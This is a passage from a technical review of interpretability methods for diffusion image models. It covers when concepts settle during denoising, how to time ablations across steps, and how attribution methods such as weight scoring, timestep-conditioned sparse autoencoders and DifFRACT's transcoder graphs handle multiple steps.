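To test whether the layout was still changeable, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. They edited the bottleneck's output $\Delta$ at each location $(i,j)$:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

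Here $f_c$ is the activation pattern that feature $c$ represents, the sum is over all features named after the object, and $\beta$ sets the strength. For style, they added the pattern of a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every location.

Sampling was divided into an early stage (the first 40% of the schedule), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%). The object test covered ten objects, and the style test covered 1,000 prompts and three styles.

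| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Style score rose | Visual change from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would put the object in the intended quarter 25% of the time, so the final-stage edits did nothing useful. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is 0 if they are identical.

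The style percentages overstate how well the edits worked, because any increase in the CLIP score for the style counted as a success, and an arbitrary change might produce one about half the time. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage, 0.007 in the early stage and 0.006 in the final stage. Early style edits changed the images most, but they rearranged the scene without giving it the style. Final edits changed only small details of texture.

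The edits also differed in strength, $\beta$, which for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. Tinaz and colleagues needed the large value early on, probably because skip connections and the network's second run without the prompt let information bypass the edit. Some of the early stage's advantage could therefore come from the stronger edit. Strength is less likely to explain the result for the cartoon style, because the team tried a wide range of strengths at every stage and only the middle stage produced the style consistently.

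The features predicted the image's layout least accurately at the first denoising step, when the layout was easiest to change, and most accurately at the end, when edits had no effect on it. A researcher who intervened only when the features best matched the finished image would probably miss a unit's effect on layout.

### When a change of prompt stops working

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, tested changeability without touching individual units. They started an image with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at some step switched to a prompt that added a concept, such as "old". The *Concept Insertion Success* (CIS) of a step is the probability that the concept appears in the finished image after a switch at that step:

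$$\mathrm{CIS}(\tau) = P\big(\text{concept appears in } x_0 \,\big|\, \text{switch from } P_b \text{ to } P_c \text{ at } \tau\big)$$

$P_b$ is the base prompt and $P_c$ the prompt with the concept. The position $\tau$ runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. A vision-language model classified each image by whether the concept was present. The researchers used 100 seeds for each curve and discarded seeds that produced the concept even under the base prompt. If too few seeds remained, they also steered the base run away from the concept.

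The experiments covered about 800 concept descriptions and five text-to-image models, with each concept placed in eight contexts. Sammani and colleagues summarise a curve by $\tau_{50}$, the latest point at which a switch still works half the time. A larger $\tau_{50}$ means the concept settles earlier.

Properties of the whole scene, such as style, weather, season, time of day and colour, settled earliest and most abruptly. Age and gender settled around the middle. Accessories could still be changed later, with a $\tau_{50}$ of 0.41 in SDXL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A switch after about 24 of SDXL's 40 steps therefore still added the accessory half the time. *SPARE* (2026) reports a similar test with Stable Diffusion, in which a switch from "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps no longer changed the colour.

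Timing varies widely between contexts, which these averages don't show. In SDXL, the researchers could add a baby later in denoising when the scene was a playground than when it was a bus stop, but they could add a teenager later at the bus stop. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, generally had to enter the prompt earlier than common ones. Two concepts can also affect each other's timing. When the researchers added "female" and "sketch" together, both stayed changeable longer.

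Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev use rectified flow, a form of flow matching. In these models, concepts settled more abruptly, and often earlier, than in the other three. Differences between the models' schedules may explain part of this, because $\tau$ measures position in a model's schedule, and the same position can correspond to different noise levels in different models.

A CIS curve shows when a prompt switch comes too late, but not which steps are enough to produce the concept, because a prompt introduced at the tenth step stays in place for every later step. This helps explain why style settles early in these experiments even though Tinaz and colleagues changed it best in the middle stage. Their early edits stopped before that stage began, whereas an early prompt switch continues through it. A direct edit can also change the image more strongly than a prompt does, and Tinaz and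 colleagues used a lower threshold for success.

### Why removal is harder to time than insertion

Sammani and colleagues also tested the opposite switch, starting with the concept in the prompt and removing it partway through. This seems more relevant to ablation, which usually removes something. They call the measure Concept Deletion Success, even though a *low* value means that the concept disappeared.

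Removal stopped working considerably earlier in denoising than insertion did, and the timing varied between concepts and prompts. The researchers found removal less stable and harder to interpret, and they give two reasons. The concept prompt has influenced the run from the first step, so the image has already begun to develop in that direction. Removal can also mean different things, since a hat can simply be left out but night has to be replaced with another time of day. They therefore used insertion as their main measure.

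Both kinds of switch help in planning an ablation. If the researcher turns a unit off partway through denoising, the earlier steps have already used it, as in the removal test. If the researcher turns it off at the start and back on later, the remaining steps may still add the concept because the prompt contains it, as in the insertion test.

Suppose removal works only if it begins before $\tau = 0.8$, but insertion remains possible until $\tau = 0.5$. An ablation that starts at 0.7 may be too late, and one that ends at 0.6 may leave enough time for the concept to return. A window from the start to at least 0.5 avoids both problems. This window is only a starting hypothesis, because a new prompt affects many more units than the single one being ablated.

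Other experiments are consistent with this. *DifFRACT* reports that suppressing a group of cat features in the first two steps of the four-step FLUX.1 schnell removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it in 36 attempts. The low retention that Lee and colleagues measured in a 50-step model is also consistent with this.

### Suppressing a concept in separate windows

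In *Not All Steps Matter*, Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) applied the same suppression during different windows of denoising steps, which is close to the experiment an ablation study needs. They targeted components of the weight matrices that attention heads use to pass information from the prompt to the image. They ranked these components by how strongly they responded to a concept and switched off the top 20%.

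The main test ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 30 deterministic denoising steps on prompts designed to make it produce nudity. A detector counted the images that contained nudity, and the last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| Steps with suppression | Images with nudity | Reduction (points) | Reduction per step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | – | – |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.91 | 6.4 |
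| 5–10 | 57.64% | 12.12 | 2.4 |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 6.58 | 0.7 |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 2.33 | 0.2 |
| All | 18.54% | 51.22 | 1.7 |

Suppressing the concept only in the first five steps produces most of the effect, but leaves twice as many images with nudity as suppressing it at every step. The reductions from suppressing it in each of the four windows separately sum to 52.94 points, close to the 51.22 points from suppressing it at every step. The effects of single windows are therefore nearly additive on average in this case, but they may not be for an individual image or another concept.

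Late suppression also weakened the match between image and text more on ordinary prompts. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.54 to 31.12 with suppression in the last ten steps, but only to 31.47 with suppression in the first five. A researcher who saw only that late suppression changed the images could wrongly conclude that the components produced nudity late in sampling.

Bandara and colleagues also measured how active the components were for 36 concepts by comparing the output of the attention layers with and without the concept in the prompt. Half of the total activity had occurred by step 4.2 for sensitive content such as nudity and violence, by step 6.3 for objects and by step 8.7 for styles. The order was the same in SDXL.

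Style therefore stayed active longest, although Sammani and colleagues found that it was among the earliest to settle. Both findings can be true, because attention layers may keep passing on information about a style after it is fixed in the image. Bandara and colleagues infer that style needs continuous suppression, but they compared separate windows only for nudity, so the inference about style still needs to be tested. Even for nudity, activity predicted the effect of intervening only imperfectly. Intervening in the last ten steps, which had 12% of the activity, produced less than 5% of the full reduction.

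### Ablating attention heads over all steps and early steps

In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) ablated individual attention heads to learn why one concept in a prompt sometimes crowds out the other. For example, given "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", Stable Diffusion usually draws the castle and leaves out the coaster. They collected 300 such prompts and compared them with 500 prompts for which the model reproduces memorised training images.

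One way to ablate a head is to multiply its attention scores by 0.00001 before the model converts them into weights. This replaces the head's usual behaviour with nearly equal attention to every word of the prompt, rather than setting its output to zero. One set of experiments ablated heads this way throughout sampling, and another did so only from timestep 50, the first step, to timestep 40.

| Ablation | Memorised images, SD 1.4 | Dominance, SD 1.4 | Dominance, SD 2.1 |
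|---|---|---|---|
| One head, all steps: prompts fixed by at least one head | 77.6% | 45.3% | 12.0% |
| Two or three heads, all steps | More images fixed | More images degraded, few more fixed | Mostly unchanged |
| Two or three heads, early steps only | More images fixed | More images degraded, few more fixed | Mostly unchanged |

The percentages in the first row count a prompt as fixed if ablating any one of the model's heads works, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 of these heads. The success rate of a typical head must be lower, and some successes may be luck. The comparison between memorisation and dominance is more informative, because both had the same number of attempts in that model. Jeong and Lee conclude that memorisation depends on a few heads, while many heads contribute to dominance.

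Ablating only in the early steps gave the same pattern as ablating throughout. Intervening in the early steps may therefore be enough to study this problem, with fewer image changes later on. But Jeong and Lee didn't try ablating only in the late steps, so they can't rule out an effect there too.

### Strong activity without a strong effect

Attention patterns also gave an early sign of dominance. At the first step in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the dominant concept received the most attention of any word in layers 8 to 10 for 84% of the prompts. Jeong and Lee then strengthened attention to the suppressed word and weakened it to the dominant one during the early steps, but the dominance score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell only from 80.08 to 74.76. The heads whose ablation helped were mostly in layers 1 to 6, whereas dominance was easiest to read in layers 8 to 10.

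*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports an even weaker link between activity and effect. An attention sink is a position in the input that receives an unusually large share of a head's attention. In Stable Diffusion 3, sinks were strongest in the early steps. But blocking each head's strongest sink in a middle layer barely changed how well the images matched the text. Over 553 prompts, the average difference in CLIP score was −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). Blocking sinks only early, only in the middle or only late didn't reduce the match either.

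Blocking the sinks changed the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions.

Interventions can also have an effect where a concept is hard to read from the activations. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing the middle-layer activations for objects changed the model's count, even though a simple classifier could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, the classifier could read the count, but replacing the activations had no effect. A researcher who tests a diffusion model's unit only at the steps where a concept is easy to read could miss the steps where the unit affects the output most.

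### Finding when a concept settles

Before ablating anything, the researcher can measure when the concept settles in the unmodified model. One way is prompt switching, and another is restarting the same image many times. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) used restarts on a model of CIFAR-10 images. Khilar paused 320 runs at 12 noise levels and restarted each run 12 times from every pause with fresh noise. An outcome counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the original run at that level and at every lower one.

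The model settled on vehicle or animal at about twice the noise level at which it settled on a class, such as horse or truck. This fits the earlier prediction that widely separated groups of images divide first. *Critical windows* (2024) is named after the narrow intervals in which a model determines a feature of the image. *Blink of an eye* (2025) calculates that, for two round clusters of data, the width of this window doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

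Restarting needs a stochastic sampler, because every restart of a deterministic run gives the same image. It also tests only whether fresh noise can change the outcome. An ablation changes the network, so it may still alter a concept that fresh noise no longer can.

Khilar's experiment took 46,080 restarts, though a pilot for one concept could use far fewer images and noise levels. A method that needs less compute tracks when a classifier's scores for many noisy images split into two groups. It ranked pairs of classes in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.88, but didn't give reliable noise levels. It can therefore suggest which concept to test early, but not where to end the window.

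### From coarse windows to fine ones

If no pilot is available, the published results suggest where to begin.

| Outcome | First window to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | First 40% of the schedule | Feature edits in SD 1.4 |
| Style, weather, season | Start to 80% | Prompt switches, plus feature edits for style |
| Age, gender | Start to 60% | Prompt switches in five models |
| Accessories | Start to 80% | Prompt switches in five models |
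| Fine texture | Last 20% | Feature edits in SD 1.4 |

These windows are deliberately wide because most of the evidence comes from prompts or edited features, and a particular unit may have an effect in only a small part of the window. The researcher should also ablate the unit at every step as a reference.

The next task is to find where the effect begins and ends. With 50 steps in five blocks of ten, the researcher can ablate from the start through the end of each block, and then from the beginning of each block to the end of sampling. The first series shows how long the ablation must last, and the second shows how late it can start. Together they take 250 network passes per unit and seed if the runs share their common steps:

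$$\underbrace{50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10}_{\text{ablation from the start}} + \underbrace{40 + 30 + 20 + 10}_{\text{ablation to the end}} = 250$$

Windows with equal numbers of steps can cover very different ranges of noise. In one of the many-step runs of Lee and colleagues, eight steps near the start lowered the noise level from 13.1 to 6.2, while eight steps near the end lowered it from 0.44 to 0.04. A constant shift in the predicted noise would have a direct effect 17 times as large in the early window. Researchers should report both the step numbers and the noise levels at the two ends of each window. Shorter windows at the start, like the five-step ones that Bandara and colleagues used, also show more detail where effects often change fastest.

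Suppose a unit increases the area covered by trees. Ablating it from the start through step 10 removes 2% of that area, and ablating it through step 20 removes 30%. The loss jumps somewhere between those steps, so the researcher next ablates through step 15 and keeps halving the interval. Narrowing the jump to a single step takes at most four more windows, including the one that ends at step 15.

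That precision is useful only if the results across seeds support it. In Khilar's experiments, different reasonable definitions of "settled" moved the result by about one point on the grid of noise levels, or a factor of about 1.5. A fitted curve gives a more stable summary than a single threshold. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) fits separate S-shaped curves for coarse and fine structure and takes the 50% point of each curve as the commitment time for that structure. Such a curve would be misleading if a longer ablation had a smaller effect than a shorter one, which can happen when changes at different steps cancel. In that case, it is better to report the measured values.

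Each window also needs a control, such as ablating the same number of random units from the same layer over the same steps. Ablating almost anything in the first few steps could rearrange the scene, so a large change there may mean only that the image is easy to alter at that point. If ablating random units removes as many trees as ablating the chosen unit, the trees are easy to change in that window, but the comparison gives no evidence that the chosen unit plays a special part in producing them.

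The final measurement should again use new seeds and give a separate result for each concept, even for the same unit. For example, a unit could affect a tree's position during the first ten steps and the texture of its bark during the last ten. Averaging these effects, or choosing one window for both, could produce a result that doesn't describe either effect.

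## Attributing an image to units across many steps

The windows in the previous section help a researcher test a unit they have already chosen. A researcher may instead start with a finished image of a cat and want to know which units produced the cat, and at which steps. Ablating every unit at every step would take too long, so most attribution methods use gradients or sparse features to narrow the search. The methods differ mainly in how they handle a unit's separate activations at each denoising step.

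### One score for the whole run

An early approach was *causal tracing*, which researchers first used to find the layers of language models that store facts. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, copy one layer's activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, and check whether the original answer returns. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to diffusion models in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. According to *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024), they found knowledge spread over several parts of the U-Net and the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, whereas facts in language models had seemed to be stored mostly in the middle feed-forward layers.

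Nguyen and colleagues scored individual weights instead of layers. The model uses the same weights at every step, so setting one to zero is automatically an ablation over the whole run. If $J$ measures how strongly the model generates a concept, the score of weight $w_i$ is

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

This is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations, so it estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were zero. Scoring every weight takes one forward and one backward pass. The alternative is to ablate random sets of weights and fit a linear model to the results. An earlier study of image classifiers used 100,000 evaluations per prediction to do this.

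To find the weights that produce a concept, Nguyen and colleagues define $J$ as

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_b, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\big\|^2$$

where $c$ is a prompt with the concept and $c_b$ is a neutral one, such as an empty prompt. $J$ is large when the concept changes the predicted noise a lot. The average over $t$ removes the step from the score. A weight that matters a great deal at high noise can score the same as one that matters a little at every noise level.

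The gradient also passes through only one run of the network, not from one step to the next, so the score averages immediate effects. To measure the terminal effect, the researchers had to remove the weights and generate images.

They did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten object classes, such as churches and golf balls. For each class, they set the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights in the feed-forward layers to zero and generated 500 images. On average, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the intended class fell from 78.2% to 1.8% for the target class, and from 78.2% to 71.2% for the other nine. The highest-scoring weights therefore had a large and fairly specific effect on the finished image.

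Some weights have negative scores, meaning they suppress the concept. To find them, Nguyen and colleagues used a different $J$, the negative of the training loss on five real photographs of the class. Removing these weights raised recognition of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2% and of cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition of cassette players rose only from 15.6% to 18.6%.

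In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the weights that suppress a concept instead of removing those that produce it. Multiplying the suppressing weights by 1.5 left average recognition of the target at about 78%, but multiplying them by 2 reduced it to 3.5%. A straight-line score cannot predict such a threshold because it uses only the slope at the original weights.

Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights can be compatible with the earlier finding that it is spread out. The procedure removes at most a fixed share of each row in every layer it edits, so the removed weights are few but spread through the network by design.

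The paper leaves attribution to a particular stage of denoising for future work. A simple start would be to restrict the average in $J$ to a range of noise levels and then zero the selected weights only at those steps. This would give a separate score for each range, but each score would still estimate an immediate effect.

### Giving the step to the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can find more interpretable units than single weights, but the activations it represents change during denoising. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder at each step, but then feature 812 at one step, for example, has no connection to feature 812 at another.

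TIDE (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of features for all steps of a diffusion transformer so that a researcher can follow the same feature from the first step to the last. Its encoder receives the timestep as an extra input.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use a similar design at the bottleneck of a U-Net. With $h$ as the activation at one image location, the autoencoder computes

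$$z = \phi\big(W_\eta(h + e(t) - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_\eta\big), \qquad \hat h = W_\psi z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $e(t)$ is a learned code for the timestep, $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, and $z$ holds the feature activations. Only the encoder depends on $t$, so the timestep can change how strongly a feature responds but not the direction it represents in the activations.

He and colleagues found that including the timestep improved reconstruction only slightly. *DifFRACT* compared networks with and without it more closely, in two layers of a model that processes text and image in separate streams. In the image stream, the timestep made almost no difference. In the text stream, leaving it out roughly doubled the error in one layer and, in the other, meant the network needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error. The benefit therefore depends on which activations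 the network reconstructs.

CASL also connects features to named concepts. For each concept, He and colleagues train a linear map that turns the feature activations into an edit of the bottleneck:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

CLIP guides the training, as in the h-space method of Kwon and colleagues. The researchers then keep only the feature with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ and scale it up. On 32 face photographs, the smile edit changed the smile score 4.5 times as much as it changed other attributes on average, compared with 3.2 times for the method of Kwon and colleagues. The advantage was smaller for edits to other attributes, and the ratio varied a lot between images (the standard deviation for smiles was 2.3).

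This is good evidence that the edit is precise, but much weaker evidence that the feature produces smiles in normal generation. The edit adds a column of $W_\Delta$, which He and colleagues trained to make faces smile, and does not use the direction that the decoder $W_\psi$ assigns to the feature. A fairer test of the feature would subtract its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, and check whether existing smiles disappear.

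The paper is also unclear about which steps the edit covered. The main text describes one injection during sampling, while the appendix describes an injection at every step from $t = 999$ to $t = 500$, about 50 in total. Either way, the results would be hard to compare with an ablation because both versions use the asymmetric update.

### Separating what is new at each step

With a shared set of features, a researcher can see that a feature is active at the tenth step, but not whether it has just appeared or was already there. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, try to distinguish these cases. They predict each step's activations from those of the previous step, then train the autoencoder on the prediction error.

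Suppose some content enters at the third of six recorded steps with strength 1, and 90% of it carries over to each following step.

| Recorded step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Part not predicted from the previous step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An autoencoder trained on the first row needs a feature that spans four steps, while one trained on the second row needs only a feature confined to the third step. The position of that feature shows when the content entered.

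Yeung and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recorded the output of one cross-attention layer at six points in a 50-step run, about ten steps apart, for 50,000 images. After normalising the activations $a_i$, they fitted a linear prediction for each transition and took the *residual*:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The fitted predictor explained 67% of the variance at the later points, against 57% for simply assuming that nothing changed. A single autoencoder then received the whole trajectory, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$, and represented it with 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. If $u_i$ is the part of a feature that enters at transition $i$, the feature's full course through the activations follows from

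$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

Each feature has a direction at every recorded step and a profile of when it acts. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the profile fell on one transition, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the original activations. Part of that gap comes from measuring the profiles with the same linear predictor that shaped the training. When Yeung and colleagues measured plain differences between steps instead, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

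To test whether the profiles can be used to tell when a change happened, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four possible switching times. They took the five features that changed most, added up their profiles, and read off when the change began. This gave the correct time in 60% of cases, while the autoencoder trained on the original activations did no better than the 25% expected by chance. As a control, they used the second prompt from the start, and the method correctly placed 260 of the 290 changes at the first transition.

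Yeung and colleagues also compared the residual design with a TIDE-style autoencoder on a diffusion transformer, switching the class label at one of three times. Using five features from each design, a classifier identified when the switch occurred in 62% of cases with the residual features and 54% with the TIDE-style ones. But earlier switches also tend to cause larger changes, and the two designs performed equally well once the researchers removed this size difference.

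The method can therefore help find when a change entered, but its links between steps are statistical. The matrix $W_i$ describes how activations at neighbouring recorded steps vary together across images, not what would happen if a researcher changed the earlier one.

A predictor that estimates a unit's activation from its activation at the previous step can be wrong about the effect of an ablation. Suppose a unit normally has activation 1 at two consecutive steps, and the fitted predictor estimates the second activation as 0.9 times the first plus 0.1. If the researcher sets the first activation to zero, the predictor gives 0.1 for the second. But the network computes the second activation from the new noisy state, not from the old activation. In a 50-step run, a change at one step may barely alter that state, so the unit could return to almost 1. Yeung and colleagues leave the causal role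 of their features open.

### How DifFRACT traces a feature

DifFRACT starts from a single internal feature, such as one that responds to cat eyes, and works backwards to find what activated it. Most of the experiments use FLUX.1 schnell, the four-step model from the earlier watercolor example. Its first 19 blocks process text and image in separate streams, each with its own feed-forward layer in every block. The streams exchange information only through attention.

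**Transcoders.** A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the network. A *transcoder* instead takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features describe what the layer does. The researchers condition it on the denoising step by rescaling and shifting the input $x$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

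$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mod}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The value just before ReLU is the feature's *preactivation*. Each of the first 16 blocks has two transcoders, for a total of 32, and each transcoder has 49,152 features. Training a group of six transcoders took about ten hours on an H100 graphics card.

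**The frozen replacement model.** Attention and normalisation are nonlinear, so there is no unique way to divide a feature's activation among its causes. To get around this, the researchers run the original model once for a given prompt, seed and step and save its internal values. They then make three substitutions:

1. Each normalisation layer keeps the scaling factor from the saved run.
2. Each attention layer keeps its saved attention weights, so it still moves information between positions but can't change where it looks.
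3. Each feed-forward layer becomes its transcoder plus the saved reconstruction error.

On the saved input, the result matches the original model's apart from rounding. But as long as the same features stay active, the target's preactivation is now a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier feature activations, errors and inputs.

**The attribution formula.** The contribution of an earlier feature $j$ to the target is

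$$A_{j \to \text{target}} = z_j\,\big(\mathbf{g} \odot \text{gate}\big)^{\top} \mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction it adds to its stream. The gate is the block's scaling of the feed-forward output at this step. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ measures how sensitive the target's preactivation is to the stream just after that block. If $z_j$ is 2 and the rest of the product is 0.3, feature $j$ contributes 0.6. A feature with a negative contribution lowers the target's preactivation. Before pruning, the contributions sum exactly to the preactivation minus the constant.

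To build the graph, the researchers first run a single backward pass, which gives the contributions of everything that feeds the target. They then treat the most influential sources as new targets and repeat the process, 50 at a time, for up to 1,000 backward passes. Building a graph took a median of 40 minutes on one H100. For a target in the image stream, the typical graph had about 10,000 nodes. Merging the same feature at different image positions reduced this to about 900, and pruning weak nodes left about 310.

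The finished graph explains only part of the target. For image-stream targets, on average, named features accounted for 46% of the quantity to explain, error nodes for 30%, and the model's inputs for 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For text-stream targets, features accounted for 84%.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Because the replacement model is linear by construction, agreement with it would prove little. The researchers therefore removed features from the original model and measured how much the preactivations of other features changed. In each of 86 graphs, they took 30 influential features and compared the predicted and measured effects of each on the others. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs with image-stream targets and 0.55 for those with text-stream targets, so the graphs are useful but far from exact. The test covers only effects within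 one run of the network, and measuring effects on the finished image requires separate experiments.

The cat experiment from the previous section is the most relevant. It suppressed a group of text-stream features in either the first two or the last two of the four steps, using 12 prompts with three seeds each. Three annotators judged the images without knowing the condition. Early suppression removed the cat in 26 of the 36 images (72.2%), and late suppression did not remove it in any.

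The contrast is too large to be due to chance, although with 36 images the true rate for late suppression could be as high as about 10%. The intervention was also much stronger than an ablation. It multiplied the features' activations by −30, so an activation of 2 became −60, whereas ablation would have set it to 0. The experiment shows that even suppressing the cat features this strongly had no such effect late in sampling, but it doesn't measure the effect of ablating them early.

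Another experiment shows why it helps to know about negative contributions. The graph for a cat feature included a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses the cat feature. On prompts for a dog, reversing this suppressor alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 1 of 36 images, and doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. A researcher who tested only the suppressor would have concluded that it had no effect. The combined intervention also used different strengths, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the suppressor's contribution.

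The graphs' advantage over correlation can be small. In one experiment, the model tended to draw objects in their usual red even when the prompt asked for another colour. The researchers suppressed a red feature together with three others, chosen either from its graph or because they tended to be active along with it. Suppressing the graph-chosen set produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for the correlated set, a difference that was not statistically significant. An annotator judged that the intervention destroyed the object in 13.8% of images with the graph-chosen set and 21.7% with the correlated set. The advantage in colour was clearer in the 50-step model FLUX.1 dev. Among images that were red before the intervention, suppressing the graph-chosen set corrected 81.9% and suppressing the correlated set corrected 62.7%, according to a vision-language model.

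A graph can also change with the seed, so one graph is not enough to describe how the model handles a prompt. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue feature contained a few weak red features on three of five seeds, and amplifying them turned the cup red. On the other two seeds, the graph did not contain those red features, and amplifying them coloured the background instead.

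### No connections between steps

A DifFRACT graph explains one feature at one denoising step. It treats the noisy image at the start of that step as an input and doesn't trace how earlier steps produced it. A researcher can build a graph for each of the four steps, but no edges will connect features in different graphs. Each graph for FLUX.1 dev took an average of 46 minutes on an A100, so 50 graphs for one feature and one seed would take about 38 hours.

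The other methods leave the same gap in different ways.

| Method | What it scores | How it handles the step | What connects the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Single weights | Averages over noise levels | Nothing |
| TIDE | Autoencoder features | Gives the timestep to the encoder | The same features at every step |
| He and colleagues | Autoencoder features matched to concepts | Gives the timestep to the encoder | The same features at every step |
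| Yeung and colleagues | Features that span the run | Trains on changes between steps | A fitted linear prediction |
| *DifFRACT* | Contributions of one feature to another | Builds a separate graph for each step | Nothing |

The missing edges affect how we should read DifFRACT's results over time. DifFRACT built graphs for 20 image features at all four steps. The text stream's share of attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and the image stream accounted for the rest. FLUX.1 dev showed nearly the same shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still accounted for about 36% at the lowest noise level tested.

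The 5% figure understates the prompt's influence on what the model does at the last step. By then, the noisy image already contains a cat that the text features helped produce, and the graph counts this cat as image input. If the graph had edges between steps, some of the image stream's share would trace back to the text features of the first step. The cat experiment fits this reading, since suppressing those features early usually removed the cat from the finished image.

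A numerical check in the same paper suggests that effects carried from one step to the next can be substantial. The researchers used the frozen replacement model at one step and the original model at all the others. The two models differ only by rounding. Substituting at the first step changed the final result about 18 times as much as substituting at the last, measured by root-mean-square difference. If rounding errors are of similar size at each step, the later steps must have amplified the early errors considerably.

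### What attribution across steps would need

The sampler itself supplies the first missing connection. FLUX.1 schnell predicts a velocity $v_k$ at each step $k$, and its four steps start at noise levels of about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each step subtracts a quarter of the velocity from the state. The state before the fourth step is therefore

$$x_4 = x_1 - \tfrac14\,(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$$

where $x_1$ is the starting noise. The model turns the state into its image input with a linear projection, so DifFRACT's accounting can continue through this sum. Let $q$ be the gradient of a fourth-step target with respect to $x_4$ in the frozen model. The contribution of the noisy image then splits exactly:

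$$q^\top x_4 = q^\top x_1 - \tfrac14\,q^\top v_1 - \tfrac14\,q^\top v_2 - \tfrac14\,q^\top v_3$$

For example, a total contribution of 8 might consist of −1 from the starting noise, 6 from the first step, 2 from the second and 1 from the third. The calculation uses only the saved velocities, so it requires no further network runs. It would show which earlier steps supplied the image content that the target depends on.

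To find the responsible features, the researcher can treat $-\tfrac14\,q^\top v_1$ as a new target and trace it through the first step. The trace must pass through the whole network because the last block outputs the velocity. DifFRACT's transcoders cover only the first 16 of the 57 blocks. Ordinary gradients could carry the trace through the remaining blocks, but they would not reveal any features there.

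This split also covers only direct effects, because it holds the later velocities at their recorded values. To include the response of the later steps, the researcher has to propagate the gradient back through them. Let $q_k$ be the gradient of the target with respect to the state before step $k$, now in the original model, because saved attention weights can't respond to a change. Then

$$q_k = \Big(I - \tfrac14\,\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top} q_{k+1}$$

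The identity matrix $I$ carries the direct effect, and the second term adds the network's response. The estimated contribution of feature $j$ at step $k$ to the later target is

$$A_{j,k \to \text{target}} = -\tfrac14\; z_{j,k}\,\Big(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial z_{j,k}}\Big)^{\!\top} q_{k+1}$$

A change in an early feature can reach a late one through the responses of any combination of the steps in between. The backward pass sums over all these routes, so the researcher doesn't have to list them. If the target is a score of the finished image instead of a feature, the same pass gives an attribution for every unit at every step. With classifier-free guidance, $v_k$ combines two evaluations of the network, and the gradient has to pass through both.

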